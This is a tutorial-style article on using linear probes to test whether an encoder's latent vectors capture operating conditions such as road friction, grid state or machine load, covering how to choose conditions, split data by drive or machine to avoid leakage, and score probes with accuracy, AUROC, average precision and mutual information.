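# Testing whether a learned latent representation has captured operating conditions: linear separability and its limits

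## Operating conditions, encoders and the linear test

Engineers use linear separability to check what a neural network has learned about a machine's operating conditions, such as whether the road is wet or dry, or the load heavy or light. Many monitoring and control systems begin with an encoder, a network that turns a large set of sensor readings into a short vector of numbers for later software to use. Two conditions are linearly separable if a single flat boundary through the space of these vectors can separate the recordings made under one condition from those made under the other.

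Such a check is useful for power grids, for example. A grid operator has to know whether the grid would survive a contingency, meaning a sudden fault such as a short circuit on a line or the loss of a large load. Operators usually assess this minutes to hours ahead, while there is still time to act. The direct method is to simulate the fault by solving the grid's equations in small time steps. For a large grid, those equations can contain thousands of variables, and the simulations take too long for online use, according to Arowolo, Yang and Cremer (2026), in *Revisiting data-driven dynamic security assessment with a tabular foundation model*. Researchers therefore train classifiers on simulations run in advance, and some compress the measurements first. Sun, Konstantelos and Strbac, in *A Deep Learning-Based Feature Extraction Framework for System Security Assessment*, mapped load and wind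 data from the French transmission grid onto a standard test network with 118 nodes, then compressed the 604 quantities describing each state into two.

An operator who judges the grid secure from two numbers needs a way to check that those numbers still contain the information the judgment depends on. The same problem arises with robots. In the experiments of *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026), a robot gets its own position and speed from motion sensors, but an obstacle appears only in the camera image. A safety check that uses the compressed vector can react to the obstacle only if the encoder has kept information about it.

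### Conditions and safety labels

An operating condition is a circumstance in which a system runs, such as load, grid topology (which lines connect which nodes), road friction, weather, payload or temperature. A safety label records whether a state or an outcome was judged safe or unsafe. For example, a wet road is an operating condition, while a skid is an unsafe outcome. Many cars cross wet roads without skidding, and some skid on dry ones, so a vector that shows perfectly whether the road is wet may still predict skids poorly.

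Grid research records operating conditions separately from security labels. In *Semi-Supervised Multi-Task Learning Based Framework for Power System Security Assessment*, Za'ter, Sajadi and Hodge (2024) describe each case by its pre-fault operating condition (power, voltages and phase angles across the network) and label it secure or insecure only after simulating the fault. The label also depends on the fault scenario, which Arowolo and colleagues define as the network's topology and the location and duration of the fault. The same operating condition can therefore be secure against a fault on one line but not on another.

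A label also carries a convention inside it. Both groups use a transient stability index, which starts from the largest angle δ, in degrees, that opens between any two generators after the fault:

TSI = (360 − δ) / (360 + δ)

Arowolo and colleagues mark the grid stable when the index is above zero, while Za'ter and colleagues mark it insecure when the index is below 10%. A fault that drives two generators 320 degrees apart gives an index of about 6%, so the same fault counts as stable under the first rule and insecure under the second.

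The operating condition is also distinct from the physical state of the equipment. *Learning to Test* (2026), a paper on detecting instability, gives an example in which the state is crack length or corrosion depth, and the context consists of humidity, temperature, salinity and load cycles.

### Encoders and what training makes them keep

An encoder E maps an observation x to a shorter vector z = E(x), called the latent, latent code or latent representation. An unsupervised encoder learns without condition or safety labels, and there are several ways to train one.

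An autoencoder pairs the encoder with a decoder, a second network that reconstructs x from z. Training reduces the squared difference between x and its reconstruction, so z tends to keep features whose loss would greatly increase this error. The encoder can drop a faint signal with almost no increase in the error, even when safety depends on that signal.

A variational autoencoder maps each input to a probability distribution over latents instead of a single point, usually described by a mean and a spread for each coordinate. A penalty during training pulls these distributions towards a chosen one, commonly the standard normal. Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2018) used a variational autoencoder to extract features, without supervision, from a grid's monitoring data for assessing its long-term voltage stability.

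A predictive encoder, also called a joint-embedding encoder, is trained without reconstructing its input. A second network, the predictor, forecasts the latent of a later observation from the current latent, often with the intervening commands as an extra input. An encoder that always produced the same latent would make this forecast trivially perfect, so designers add safeguards, such as penalties that keep the latents spread out. Spotorno, Leal Filho and Fröhlich (2026), in *What Do Latent Predictive Vehicle Representations Retain?*, trained an encoder of this type on simulated driving. It turned half a second of 22 recorded signals into 64 numbers, and the predictor learned to forecast the latents half a second and one second later. When the predictor also receives commands, it and the encoder form a world model, which predicts how observations or latents will change under given actions.

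The choice of prediction target can determine what the latent holds. Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Can Latent World Models Know?*, simulated a robot finger pushing objects that looked identical but differed in mass, drag and contact stiffness. They then used linear regression to predict stiffness from the trained models' latents, scoring it by R², where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. A model that received touch signals but was not trained to predict them scored −0.01, while a model that saw only images but was trained to predict touch scored 0.43. The touch signals did contain information about stiffness, since a separate estimator trained to recover it from the raw sensor streams scored 0.78. Giving an encoder data from the right sensor therefore does not guarantee that the latent will show what the sensor measured.

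A semi-supervised encoder trains partly on an objective like those above and partly on labels. Za'ter and colleagues minimise a weighted sum,

L = α L_recon + β L_class,

where L_recon is the reconstruction error, L_class is the error of a secure/insecure classifier that reads z, and α and β set the balance. Such training pushes secure and insecure states apart deliberately. With an unsupervised encoder, any separation between conditions is a by-product.

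### The flat boundary

Take two sets of latents, A and B. They are linearly separable if some weight vector w and some number b satisfy

w·z + b > 0 for every z in A, and w·z + b < 0 for every z in B.

The term w·z is the sum of the coordinates of z, each multiplied by its weight. The boundary is the hyperplane where w·z + b equals zero, which is a line when the latent has two coordinates, a plane when it has three, and the flat equivalent in higher dimensions. The vector w sets the boundary's orientation, and for a given w, b sets its distance from the origin.

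If the latent has two numbers, each recording can be plotted as a point, blue for light load and red for heavy load. The two sets are linearly separable if a straight line can put all the blue points on one side and all the red points on the other. They are not linearly separable if the red points form a cluster inside a blue ring, although a circle would separate them. They are also not linearly separable if the points form four clusters at the corners of a square, with blue on one diagonal and red on the other.

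Equivalently, two finite sets are linearly separable exactly when their convex hulls share no point. A set's convex hull consists of all the weighted averages of its points; for the blue dots, it is the region inside a rubber band stretched around them. If a point p lay in both hulls and a hyperplane separated the sets, w·p + b would be positive because p is an average of blue points and negative because p is an average of red points, which is impossible. If the hulls share no point, the hyperplane that perpendicularly bisects the shortest segment between them separates the sets.

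A single recording deep inside the wrong cloud makes the convex hulls overlap, so analysts seldom require perfect separation. They fit the best flat boundary they can and report how well it sorts held-out recordings.

### Linear probes, and why the boundary should be flat

The fitted boundary is a linear probe, which is a linear classifier, or a linear regression if the condition lies on a scale, that predicts a condition or label from the latents of a frozen encoder. The encoder's own weights stay fixed while w and b adjust. Otherwise the fitting would change the encoder to suit the new labels, and the score would no longer measure the encoder actually in use. Alain and Bengio (2016) named the method in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They compare probes to thermometers and block the training signal from flowing back into the network. They also point out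 that fitting a linear classifier with the usual loss is a convex problem. The fitting can't get stuck in a local minimum, so a poor score is not due to where it started.

Processing cannot add information about the world that its input lacked, so the raw sensor readings hold at least as much information about the road surface as the latent does. A sufficiently powerful classifier might recover the surface from either, so its success would be little evidence of what the encoder had learned. A linear probe can only draw a flat boundary, so it succeeds only where the encoder has already made the surfaces linearly separable. Alain and Bengio illustrate the difference with a photograph of a lion and the same kind of image data printed as a page of hexadecimal code. The code contains more information, but only the photograph would help someone facing a lion.

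Researchers disagree about this choice of what to measure. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a critical review of the method, reports the opposing argument that the most complex probe gives the best estimate of the information present. The choice of probe can reverse how two models rank. When *Fast LeWorldModel* (2026) compared two world models on a block-pushing task, a linear probe recovered the block's angle more accurately from the older model, while a small nonlinear probe recovered it more accurately from the newer one.

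Linear probes also need relatively few labels, because a hyperplane over 64 coordinates has only 65 adjustable numbers. This is useful when labels are slow to produce. On a 68-node test grid, Za'ter and colleagues needed about 20 seconds of simulation for each contingency. A wide gap between the classes also helps. *DirectProbe* (2021), which measures the geometry of representations without training a classifier, links larger distances between differently labelled regions to easier learning and better generalisation. However, with well under 130 recordings in 64 dimensions, a hyperplane can usually fit even randomly assigned labels, so a perfect fit to such a small training set is not evidence that the representation has captured the operating conditions.

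The remaining argument is that downstream components are often simple themselves. *Learning cortical representations through perturbed and adversarial dreaming* (Deperrois, Petrovici and colleagues, 2021) cites evidence that neurons in higher visual areas carry linearly separable information about object category, whatever the background or pose, and that other brain areas can operate on it. Sun and colleagues attach a logistic regression, which separates classes with a hyperplane, to the latent while training their grid encoder. But their final security rule is a decision tree, and Za'ter and colleagues use a neural network. A latent that fails the linear test may still serve a downstream component well if that component can draw curved or stepped boundaries.

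### From probing layers to grading encoders

The earliest studies that Belinkov counts as probing date from 2015, when researchers trained classifiers on word embeddings (vectors that represent words) to predict grammatical and semantic properties. A year later, Alain and Bengio applied the idea to image networks. They fitted a separate probe at successive depths of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier. The probes' error fell at almost every step, from 94% after the first block of layers to 31% after the last, even though nobody had trained the intermediate layers to be linearly separable.

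Those probes predicted the same classes that the network had trained on. In self-supervised learning, the network instead trains on targets made from the data itself, without class labels. Researchers then freeze the encoder, fit a linear classifier to its latents using the labels, and use the classifier's accuracy to measure the encoder's quality. In *i-MAE*, Zhang and Shen (2022) applied this "linear probing" to masked autoencoders, which learn by filling in hidden patches of an image, and also studied the linear separability of the latents directly. Operating conditions can be tested in the same way. Labels such as wet road or heavy load are introduced only after training, and the probe tests whether the latents separate these conditions linearly even though the encoder wasn't trained to do so.

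### From "separable" to "fit for a safety decision"

People often draw a series of conclusions from a good probe score, and each needs its own evidence. For example, they may infer from the score that the latents for wet and dry roads are separable, then that the encoder has captured road wetness, and then that a component that reads the latent can make safety decisions that depend on wetness.

Separability is a property of a particular set of latents, while "captured" is a claim about what the encoder learned. An encoder can score well without having learned anything, though Belinkov describes how readily researchers conclude from a classifier's good performance that the model has learned the relevant information. On handwritten digits, Alain and Bengio found that the layers of an untrained network with random weights cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%. Spotorno and colleagues found that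 an untrained copy of their vehicle encoder retained the car's position, heading and speeds slightly better than the trained one. Crediting a good score to training therefore requires comparing it with a reference score, such as one from an untrained encoder or shuffled labels.

Safety decisions require more evidence. Harding's criteria for representation, which *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses, require both that the activations carry information about a property and that the system use that information in its task. Tan and colleagues show that a model can meet the first requirement without the second. A linear probe recovered drag almost perfectly from one of their models as objects glided to a stop, but the model predicted that the objects would travel farther as drag increased.

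A linear probe may identify a failure accurately, but too late to prevent it. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) had a robot arm tilt an opaque bottle that might contain rice. A linear probe on encoded camera images distinguished spills from non-spills with a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) of 0.988. Yet a world model with only the camera predicted less than a 20% chance of a spill for more than half of the action sequences that later caused one. The camera shows rice once it is on the plate but cannot show whether the bottle is full.

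The encoder may also discard a quantity that no probe tests for. *Latent Safety Filters* (Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, 2026) studies filters that check a system's safety from the latent. It constructs a system with two physical coordinates, of which the encoder keeps only one. The model of the latent is exact and the latent signals indicate "safe" throughout, but the discarded coordinate grows without limit and takes the physical system arbitrarily far into danger.

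## Choosing the conditions and building the labelled test set

A linear probe can only test for conditions that somebody has labelled, so the choice of conditions limits what the test can find. The list should start from the safety decision and include each condition that, if changed alone, would change the correct action.

### From the decision to the list

Emergency braking is a simple case. A car at speed v, on a road with friction coefficient μ (the greatest braking force divided by the car's weight), needs a braking distance of about

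d = v² / (2μg),

where g is 9.81 m/s². At 20 m/s, or 72 km/h, that is about 25 metres if μ is 0.8, as on dry asphalt, and about 102 metres if μ is 0.2, as on packed snow. If an obstacle is 40 metres ahead, the car can stop in time only if μ is above 0.51. Friction therefore belongs on the list, with a threshold of 0.51 for this speed and distance. At 10 m/s the threshold falls to 0.13, and the car could stop even on the snow.

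*Binary Road Surface Classification Using Machine Learning on Production Vehicle Signals* (Hariharan, Basiri and Singh, 2026) states that current braking systems assume dry-road friction to avoid false alarms, and that a reliable friction estimate would let them brake earlier on snow and ice.

The next step is to check whether the sensor data could reveal each condition. The input already contains the car's speed, so the encoder only has to keep it. Friction is not in the input, but it can be inferred from a few seconds of wheel speeds and torques if the tyres slip a little. They hardly slip at a steady cruise, which is why Hariharan and colleagues trained classifiers on windows of two and four seconds to pick up fainter patterns. An encoder that receives only one instant of data has much less information about friction.

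Some conditions leave no trace in the sensor data. In *Physically Interpretable Probabilistic Domain Characterization*, Halin, Piérard and colleagues (2024) show two simulated camera images that look almost identical although their weather settings differ greatly. No encoder could separate those two settings from the image alone. Such a condition should stay on the list, marked as unobservable, because handling it requires another sensor or a more cautious action.

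### Conditions that should not matter

Friction should be easy to read from a braking system's latent. In machine fault detection, the aim is often to make load and speed hard to read from the latent, because they change the vibration and current of a healthy motor and a fault detector can mistake such a change for damage.

Michau and Fink (2019), in *Unsupervised Fault Detection in Varying Operating Conditions*, studied this problem in 112 gas turbines, 12 of which had a compressor vane fail during about a year of records. They counted a detector as valid if it detected the fault and raised false alarms on no more than about 15% of healthy readings. Detectors trained on a turbine's first two months were valid for only 4 of the 12, partly because those months did not include all the normal conditions that came later. Training on nine months of data raised the number to 8. The best method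 reached 10 by adding data from a second turbine and training the encoder to align the two turbines' latents, so that another network could not identify which turbine a latent came from. If a probe could still identify the turbine from those latents, the alignment would have failed.

*Robust Fault Detection in Mechanical Multimodal Time Series via Self-Supervised Cross-Modal Reconstruction* (Jensen, Hammershøi and colleagues, 2026) tests how well a health score works across operating conditions. The model has one encoder for each type of sensor, such as vibration or current, and learns from healthy data to reconstruct each sensor's signal from the others. A large reconstruction error suggests a fault. The study treats the operating condition as one of a few known modes, such as five load levels, and excludes some modes from training.

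The table gives the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a random faulty window has a larger error than a random healthy one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Data set | Missing from training | AUC within single conditions | AUC with all conditions pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMPERE motor, one broken rotor bar | Nothing | 0.73 to 1.00 | 0.95 |
| AMPERE motor, one broken rotor bar | 50%, 75% and 100% load | 0.605 to 1.00 | 0.87 |
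| KAIST rotating machine, all faults | 2 and 4 Nm load | 0.97 to 1.00 | 0.87 |
| IMAD-DS brushless motor | 1,000 to 1,400 rpm | 0.86 to 1.00 | 0.68 |

Full load was the hardest case on the AMPERE motor. The AUC there was 0.73 even when training included full load, and 0.605 when it did not, so the unfamiliar load explains only part of the weakness. A baseline that joined the sensor signals scored 0.43 when full load was left out of training, which is worse than guessing.

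On the other two machines, the pooled score is well below every single-condition score. The model separates faulty from healthy windows at each speed, but its error on healthy windows changes with speed, so no single alarm threshold works for all speeds. Jensen and colleagues therefore set a separate threshold for each condition, equal to the running average of the errors on its healthy windows plus a multiple of their standard deviation. With these thresholds, the IMAD-DS detector caught 95% of the faulty windows, and 86% of its alarms were correct.

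This remedy requires the load or speed to be known at every moment, and it assumes that the machine is still healthy just after a change of condition. Whether load is a signal or a nuisance in the latent depends on what else the alarm component receives. If a separate sensor supplies the load, the latent does not need to contain it. If the alarm component receives only the latent, it has to recover the load from there, and it cannot choose the right threshold when the latent contains no information about the load.

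### Borrowing a list from the operational design domain

Developers of automated vehicles already list conditions in the operational design domain, the set of operating conditions under which a driving system is designed to work, including weather, place, time of day and road type. Halin and colleagues note close equivalents in shipping (the operational envelope) and railways (the operational context).

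ISO 34503 sorts driving conditions into scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements such as other traffic. It also defines a target operational domain, which covers the conditions the vehicle will meet. The operational design domain covers the conditions the vehicle can handle (*Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, 2026). The test set should include any condition that is in the target domain but outside the design domain, because the vehicle will need to recognise when it is in conditions it can't handle.

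*Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (2025) distinguishes restrictive definitions of a domain, which allow only the listed conditions, from permissive ones, which allow everything except the listed exclusions. Under a permissive definition, a condition that nobody thought of is allowed by default, and no probe will have tested for it.

A design domain is a good starting point, but it usually lists too many conditions. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) says that nobody can enumerate every driving situation, but that test cases should at least cover all the essential ones. For a probe, the braking calculation above can shorten the list by identifying the conditions that change what the car should do.

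### Classes or numbers

Many conditions are continuous, and the standard's classes may not match the decision. Rain of 2.5 to 7.6 mm per hour counts as moderate, but the rainfall at which a car should slow down could lie in the middle of that range. Recording the raw number and splitting the data at the threshold the decision uses is safer. When the threshold varies, as it does with speed in the braking example, a regression that predicts the number is more useful than any fixed pair of classes.

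When the sensor data fit more than one condition, a regression may predict an average of them. Halin and colleagues averaged the weather settings behind their two near-identical images and rendered the result, which looked very different from both. An averaged prediction can therefore describe weather that could not have produced the image. Plotting predictions against true values will show whether the regression is averaging in this way.

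Leaving out intermediate conditions makes the test easier than the real task. Hariharan and colleagues grouped dry and damp roads as "grip" and snow and ice as "slip". They excluded wet roads, slush and transitions, which they acknowledge made the problem substantially easier. They left out wet roads partly because they could not measure the depth of the water. A probe's success at separating dry asphalt from ice may be weak evidence that it can classify a road with μ close to 0.51.

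### Where the data and labels come from

Unsafe cases are rare in ordinary records. For example, a fleet of 112 turbines had 12 failures. Engineers can wait for more cases, cause them deliberately or simulate them, as in the grid studies. Simulation also gives exact labels. Halin and colleagues used it to generate 635,000 images with known weather settings.

But artificial cases can differ from natural ones. In *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models*, a study of bearing faults, Vieira, Bauler and colleagues (2025) cite earlier work in which models trained on deliberately damaged bearings did poorly on naturally worn ones. From the data set used in that work, they kept only the natural damage. A reasonable compromise is to fit the probe on simulated or staged cases and keep the few natural ones for testing.

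The source of each label also needs checking. One widely used bearing data set has no measurement of when the fault began. Shamim, Nuruzzaman and colleagues (2026, *Leakage-Robust Evaluation and Data-Scale Sensitivity of Attention-Enhanced Multi-Task Learning*) therefore labelled the first 55% of the run as one class, the next 25% as a second and the rest as a third. They state that these labels are proxies. A probe could predict them from anything that drifts with time, such as a slowly warming sensor.

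A crossed design records every level of one condition at every level of another. This prevents a probe from inferring one condition from the other, as it could in ordinary logs, where conditions tend to vary together. The AMPERE motor data cross five health states with five loads. *Guided Wave-Based Structural Awareness Under Varying Operating States via Manifold Representations* (Fan, Giovanis and Kopsaftopoulos, 2025) reports tests on an aluminium plate with five levels of damage, imitated by small weights, under each of five pulling forces. It also reports tests on a wing at all 63 combinations of nine angles to the airflow and seven airspeeds.

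In the wing data, recordings at 1 degree and 20 m/s overlapped with recordings at 3 degrees and 8 m/s in the latent space of a variational autoencoder, and the airspeed estimate was badly wrong as a result. A test set that varied the airspeed at only one angle would have missed this overlap because it would not have contained both states.

### Splitting by drive, machine or site

If nearly identical recordings appear in both the training and held-out data, the probe's score will be too high. This is called data leakage.

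Leakage is easy to cause with sensor data because engineers usually cut long recordings into overlapping windows. When each window has length L and starts a step s after the last, neighbouring windows share a fraction (L − s)/L of their data, as Platte, Thomanek and colleagues (2026) note in *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift*. In the road classifier of Hariharan and colleagues that used four-second windows, a new window started every 0.1 seconds, so neighbours shared 97.5% of their data. The researchers randomly assigned 70% of the windows to training, so a typical test window had a 1 − 0.3², or 91%, chance of having at least one of its two immediate neighbours in the training set. The classifier recognised 98% of grip windows and 92% of slip windows, but it is unknown how much of that is due to the overlap. The researchers warn of possible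 leakage, and they judged performance on unseen drives only by inspection.

An invented example shows how far the score can rise. Suppose engineers record ten drives on dry roads and ten on snow, each lasting ten minutes. Taking a four-second window every 0.1 seconds gives 5,961 windows per drive and 119,220 in total. Suppose also that the encoder has learned nothing about the road surface, but tyre pressure, payload and sensor offsets differ between drives, so each drive forms its own tight cluster in a 64-dimensional latent space.

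A random split by window puts windows from all 20 clusters in both the training and test data. With so few clusters in 64 dimensions, a hyperplane can easily separate the ten dry clusters from the ten snowy ones. Every test window lies in a cluster the probe has already fitted, so the score is close to 100%. On new drives, whose clusters lie elsewhere, the same probe would be right about half the time. The 119,220 windows therefore provide only 20 independent examples for judging the road surface.

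Vieira and colleagues ran a similar simulation with 48 bearings. Each had three features related to the fault and one much stronger feature that only identified the bearing. The best achievable accuracy from the fault features was 90.3%, but logistic regression, a common linear probe, exceeded it when the test set reused the training bearings. Logistic regression also scored higher than a small decision tree on that test set, although the tree did better on new bearings once training included at least four bearings.

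Holding out a load or speed is not enough if the same bearing appears at low load in training and at high load in testing, because its individual signature is then in both sets. Vieira and colleagues examined 18 bearing-fault papers from 2025 and found that 8 split their data at random, 9 split by condition and 1 gave no details. They recommend keeping all the data from one bearing in either the training set or the test set.

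This risk is smaller when the probe predicts an operating condition and every machine has run under all the conditions, because knowing the machine then doesn't help predict the condition. Neighbouring windows can still leak information between the training and test sets, and the score still doesn't measure how well the probe would work on a new machine.

The way data are split into training and test sets can greatly change the measured precision. Platte and colleagues trained models to recognise locations in a mine from a phone's magnetic sensor. The median precision over 112 model configurations was 0.992 with a random split, 0.797 when the phone was absent from training, and 0.532 when both the phone and the person carrying it were absent. Platte and colleagues now report the random-split result only as an upper bound.

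Location can leak in the same way. *Don't Test Where You Trained* (Poh, Rösch and Stiller, 2026) found that 89.6% of the test scenes in a standard driving benchmark lay within four metres of a training scene. Three camera-based driving models scored 3.4 to 6.1 points lower, out of 100, when the training and test areas were kept apart. The drop was concentrated in places that a training drive had passed, which suggests that the models had memorised them.

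Training and test data should be split by whatever will be new when the system is in use. *A deflection-basin fusion transformer for predicting critical pavement strains* (2026) holds out whole roads, and *Road Surface Condition Detection with Machine Learning* (2025) holds out whole camera sites. For ships, the unit is the vessel. In *Protocol before progress* (2026), a model's one-hour position error fell from 2.23 to 1.64 km when the same vessels appeared in both the training and test sets.

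If only one long recording exists, Shamim and colleagues suggest dividing it into separate blocks and assigning each block to training or testing before cutting the blocks into windows. This prevents training and test windows from overlapping, but both sets still come from the same run of the same machine, which Vieira and colleagues would count as leakage.

The data should be split before the encoder is trained, since an encoder can memorise a drive without labels. For an encoder already in use, new recordings are the safest test. Error bars should also be based on the same unit as the split. Poh and colleagues calculate theirs by resampling whole drives, because scenes from one drive resemble each other.

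### A specification to copy

The entries below are examples for a braking system and a motor fault detector. Neither the encoder nor the probe should be trained on conditions that are held out entirely.

| Item | Braking system | Motor fault detector |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | Road friction | Load |
| Role in the latent | Should be separable | Should not disturb the health score; a separate sensor supplies it |
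| Threshold | μ = 0.51 at 20 m/s with 40 m to stop; keep the raw value for other speeds | None; five levels from 0% to 100% |
| Source of label | Braking tests on the same road and day | Torque setting of the test brake |
| Unit of splitting | Whole drives, with no road shared between training and test | Whole motors |
| Held out entirely | Wet roads and one vehicle model | 75% and 100% load |

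## Fitting the linear classifier and scoring separability

Once the recordings are split by drive, machine or site, the test takes six steps:

1. Freeze the encoder and compute the latent of every window.
2. Standardise each latent coordinate by subtracting its training-set mean and dividing by its training-set standard deviation.
3. Fit the linear classifier or regression on the training latents, once for each of several regularisation strengths. Regularisation is a penalty that keeps the weights small.
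4. Keep the strength that does best on the validation data.
5. Calibrate the predicted probabilities on data that played no part in steps 3 and 4.
6. Score the finished probe once on the test data.

Standardising matters because the penalty falls hardest on coordinates with a small numerical range, which need large weights to have any effect. If the encoder stores road friction in such a coordinate, a penalised fit on the raw latents may not use it.

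The means and standard deviations used to standardise the latents have to come from the training set. If all the test drives took place on snow, subtracting their own mean would centre the snowy latents on zero and erase the shift that the probe is meant to detect. Sánchez, Reyes and colleagues (2026) apply the same rule to raw sensor readings in *LSTM vs. Feed-Forward Autoencoders for Unsupervised Fault Detection in Hydraulic Pumps*, fitting the rescaling on healthy training data only. If a coordinate hardly varies in training, dividing by its tiny standard deviation magnifies any noise in the test data. When Spotorno and colleagues standardise latents for one of their measurements, they never divide by less than a tenth of the median standard deviation.

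There is no fixed rule for how much data each step should get. Kim and colleagues split recordings held out from the encoder's training, using 80% to fit the probe, 10% to calibrate it and 10% to evaluate it. Tan and colleagues use 1,600 simulated episodes to fit their probes, holding back some to choose the penalty, and evaluate on 800 others. When there are only a few drives, engineers can choose the penalty by cross-validation, leaving out one training drive at a time. But they should not try twenty probes on the test drives and report the best score, which will partly reflect luck.

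### A worked example

Suppose a probe predicts whether each window of driving data is unsafe. The test set has 1,000 windows, of which 130 are unsafe. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose also that the probe only ever gives three probabilities:

| Predicted probability of "unsafe" | Windows | Actually unsafe | Actually safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| 0.20 | 280 | 56 | 224 |
| 0.05 | 670 | 34 | 636 |

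With an alarm threshold of 0.5 on the predicted probability, the probe finds 40 of the 130 unsafe windows and raises 10 false alarms.

### Ways of fitting the boundary

Let y be +1 for an unsafe window and −1 for a safe one. A linear program can determine whether the two classes are exactly separable. It searches for w and b that satisfy

y(w·z + b) ≥ 1 for every window.

Any separating hyperplane meets this condition once w and b are scaled up enough. The solver either returns such a hyperplane or proves that none exists, in which case the convex hulls of the two classes share a point.

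Exact separability is seldom the right test for noisy data, because one stray window can decide the result. If each of 1,000 labels independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that all of them are right is about 1 in 23,000. The result also depends on the amount of data, since adding windows can make separable classes inseparable but never the reverse. An encoder can therefore pass with 200 windows and fail with 2,000. The test is more useful for noise-free simulations, where a single exception is worth investigating.

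A support vector machine (SVM) finds the hyperplane with the largest margin, meaning the greatest distance to the nearest point of either class. For noisy data, it minimises

½‖w‖² + C Σ max(0, 1 − y(w·z + b)),

where ‖w‖ is the length of w, and C sets the cost of each window that lies on the wrong side or too close to the boundary. If the classes are separable and C is large enough, the margin is 1/‖w‖, which is half the shortest distance between the two hulls. An SVM's output is a score proportional to the distance from the boundary, so it needs a further step to produce probabilities.

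Logistic regression gives probabilities directly:

p(unsafe | z) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·z + b)).

Logistic regression is a sensible default for yes-or-no conditions because most of the scores below can be calculated from its probabilities. The fit minimises the cross-entropy, which is the average of −ln(probability given to the true label), plus a penalty λ‖w‖². Without the penalty, the fit has no solution when the training classes are linearly separable, because once w and b separate the classes, doubling them always brings every probability closer to the right answer, and the weights grow without limit.

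For a condition on a scale, such as friction or payload, ridge regression minimises

Σ (y − w·z − b)² + λ‖w‖²,

where y is now the measured value. The form in which y is recorded can matter. Tan and colleagues predict the logarithm of contact stiffness, which varies twelvefold in their simulation. Spotorno and colleagues let a car's heading keep growing past 360 degrees as it turns. Otherwise 359 degrees and 1 degree would be almost the same direction but far apart as numbers.

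### Three or more conditions

Two approaches are common when there are several classes, such as light, medium and heavy load. A one-against-rest fit trains a separate yes-or-no classifier for each class. A multinomial fit gives each class its own linear score, trains the scores together and picks the class with the highest score.

*Extracting Semantic Knowledge from GANs with Unsupervised Learning* (2022) notes that classes which a joint linear classifier can separate may not be separable one against the rest. Suppose one latent coordinate z is 0 for light load, 1 for medium and 2 for heavy. No single threshold separates medium from the other two, so the one-against-rest classifier for medium fails. But a multinomial classifier could use the scores 0.5 for light, z for medium and 2z − 1.5 for heavy, and the correct class would always have the highest score. Levels of load, speed and temperature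 are often ordered along one direction like this, so a poor one-against-rest score for a middle level is weak evidence that the latent representation has not captured the condition.

It also helps to test the classes in pairs, since an average can hide one pair that the latent confuses. Sadough, Hens and colleagues (2026), in *TriProbe*, did this for three hand gestures recorded from muscle signals. Their measure is Fisher's discriminant ratio,

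F = (μ₁ − μ₂)² / (σ₁² + σ₂²),

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the class means of one latent coordinate and σ₁ and σ₂ are its standard deviations. They report the highest value over all the coordinates. This is quick to compute and needs no fitting, but it misses a difference that is spread thinly over many coordinates, which a linear probe could add up. Sadough and colleagues also trained a separate autoencoder for each gesture. Two separately trained encoders can map even identical recordings to different places, so a large ratio between their latents may have little to do with the gestures. The comparison needs one encoder for all the classes.

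### Scores for a yes-or-no label

The scores for the worked example give very different impressions. The last column shows the scores for a probe that gives every window a 13% probability of being unsafe.

| Score | Worked example | Same answer for every window |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| AUROC | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| Average precision | 0.41 | 0.13 |
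| Normalised information | 0.22 | 0 |

Accuracy is the share of windows that the probe classifies correctly, here (40 + 860)/1,000. It looks high mainly because most windows are safe. Balanced accuracy averages the shares found in each class:

½ (40/130 + 860/870) = ½ (0.308 + 0.989) ≈ 0.65.

Accuracy and balanced accuracy both depend on the alarm threshold. If the alarm sounds at any probability above 0.1, the probe finds 96 of the 130 unsafe windows but raises 234 false alarms. Accuracy falls and balanced accuracy rises, both to 0.73. The choice between the two thresholds should depend on the consequences of missed dangers and false alarms, which neither score takes into account.

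The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), the same measure as the AUC used earlier for fault detection, doesn't require choosing a threshold. The example has 113,100 possible pairs of one unsafe and one safe window. The probe ranks 70,016 of them correctly and ties on another 34,568, which gives an AUROC of 0.77 if each tie counts as half.

Average precision also uses the whole ranking, but it concentrates on the alarms. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of unsafe windows found. Lowering the threshold step by step gives a series of precisions P₁, P₂, … and recalls R₁, R₂, …, and

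AP = Σ (Rₖ − Rₖ₋₁) Pₖ, with R₀ = 0.

In the example this is 0.308 × 0.80 + 0.431 × 0.29 + 0.262 × 0.13 ≈ 0.41.

The two scores differ most when unsafe windows are rare. If the test set had ten times as many safe windows, with the same distribution of predicted probabilities, AUROC would still be 0.77, but average precision would fall to 0.11, and 100 of the 140 alarms at the original threshold would be false. Average precision is therefore closer to what an operator would experience, provided that the test set has a realistic share of unsafe windows; staged tests usually have too many.

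The margin can also serve as a score. A window's signed distance from the boundary is y(w·z + b)/‖w‖, which is negative if the window is on the wrong side. The smallest signed distance depends on a single window, so a low percentile is more stable. In the example, 100 of the 1,000 windows are on the wrong side, so the tenth percentile is about zero. Distances depend on the scale of the latents, which makes them hard to compare between encoders even after standardising.

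### Measuring information

The last score in the table estimates how much the latent reduces uncertainty about the label. The uncertainty before seeing the latent is the entropy,

H(Y) = −0.13 ln 0.13 − 0.87 ln 0.87 ≈ 0.386 nats,

where a nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms. The mutual information I(Y;Z) is H(Y) minus the uncertainty that remains once the latent is known, H(Y|Z). Nobody can calculate H(Y|Z) without the true probability of danger at each latent. However, the probe's expected cross-entropy equals H(Y|Z) plus a penalty for the difference between its probabilities and the true ones. That penalty is never negative, so

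I(Y;Z) ≥ H(Y) − cross-entropy.

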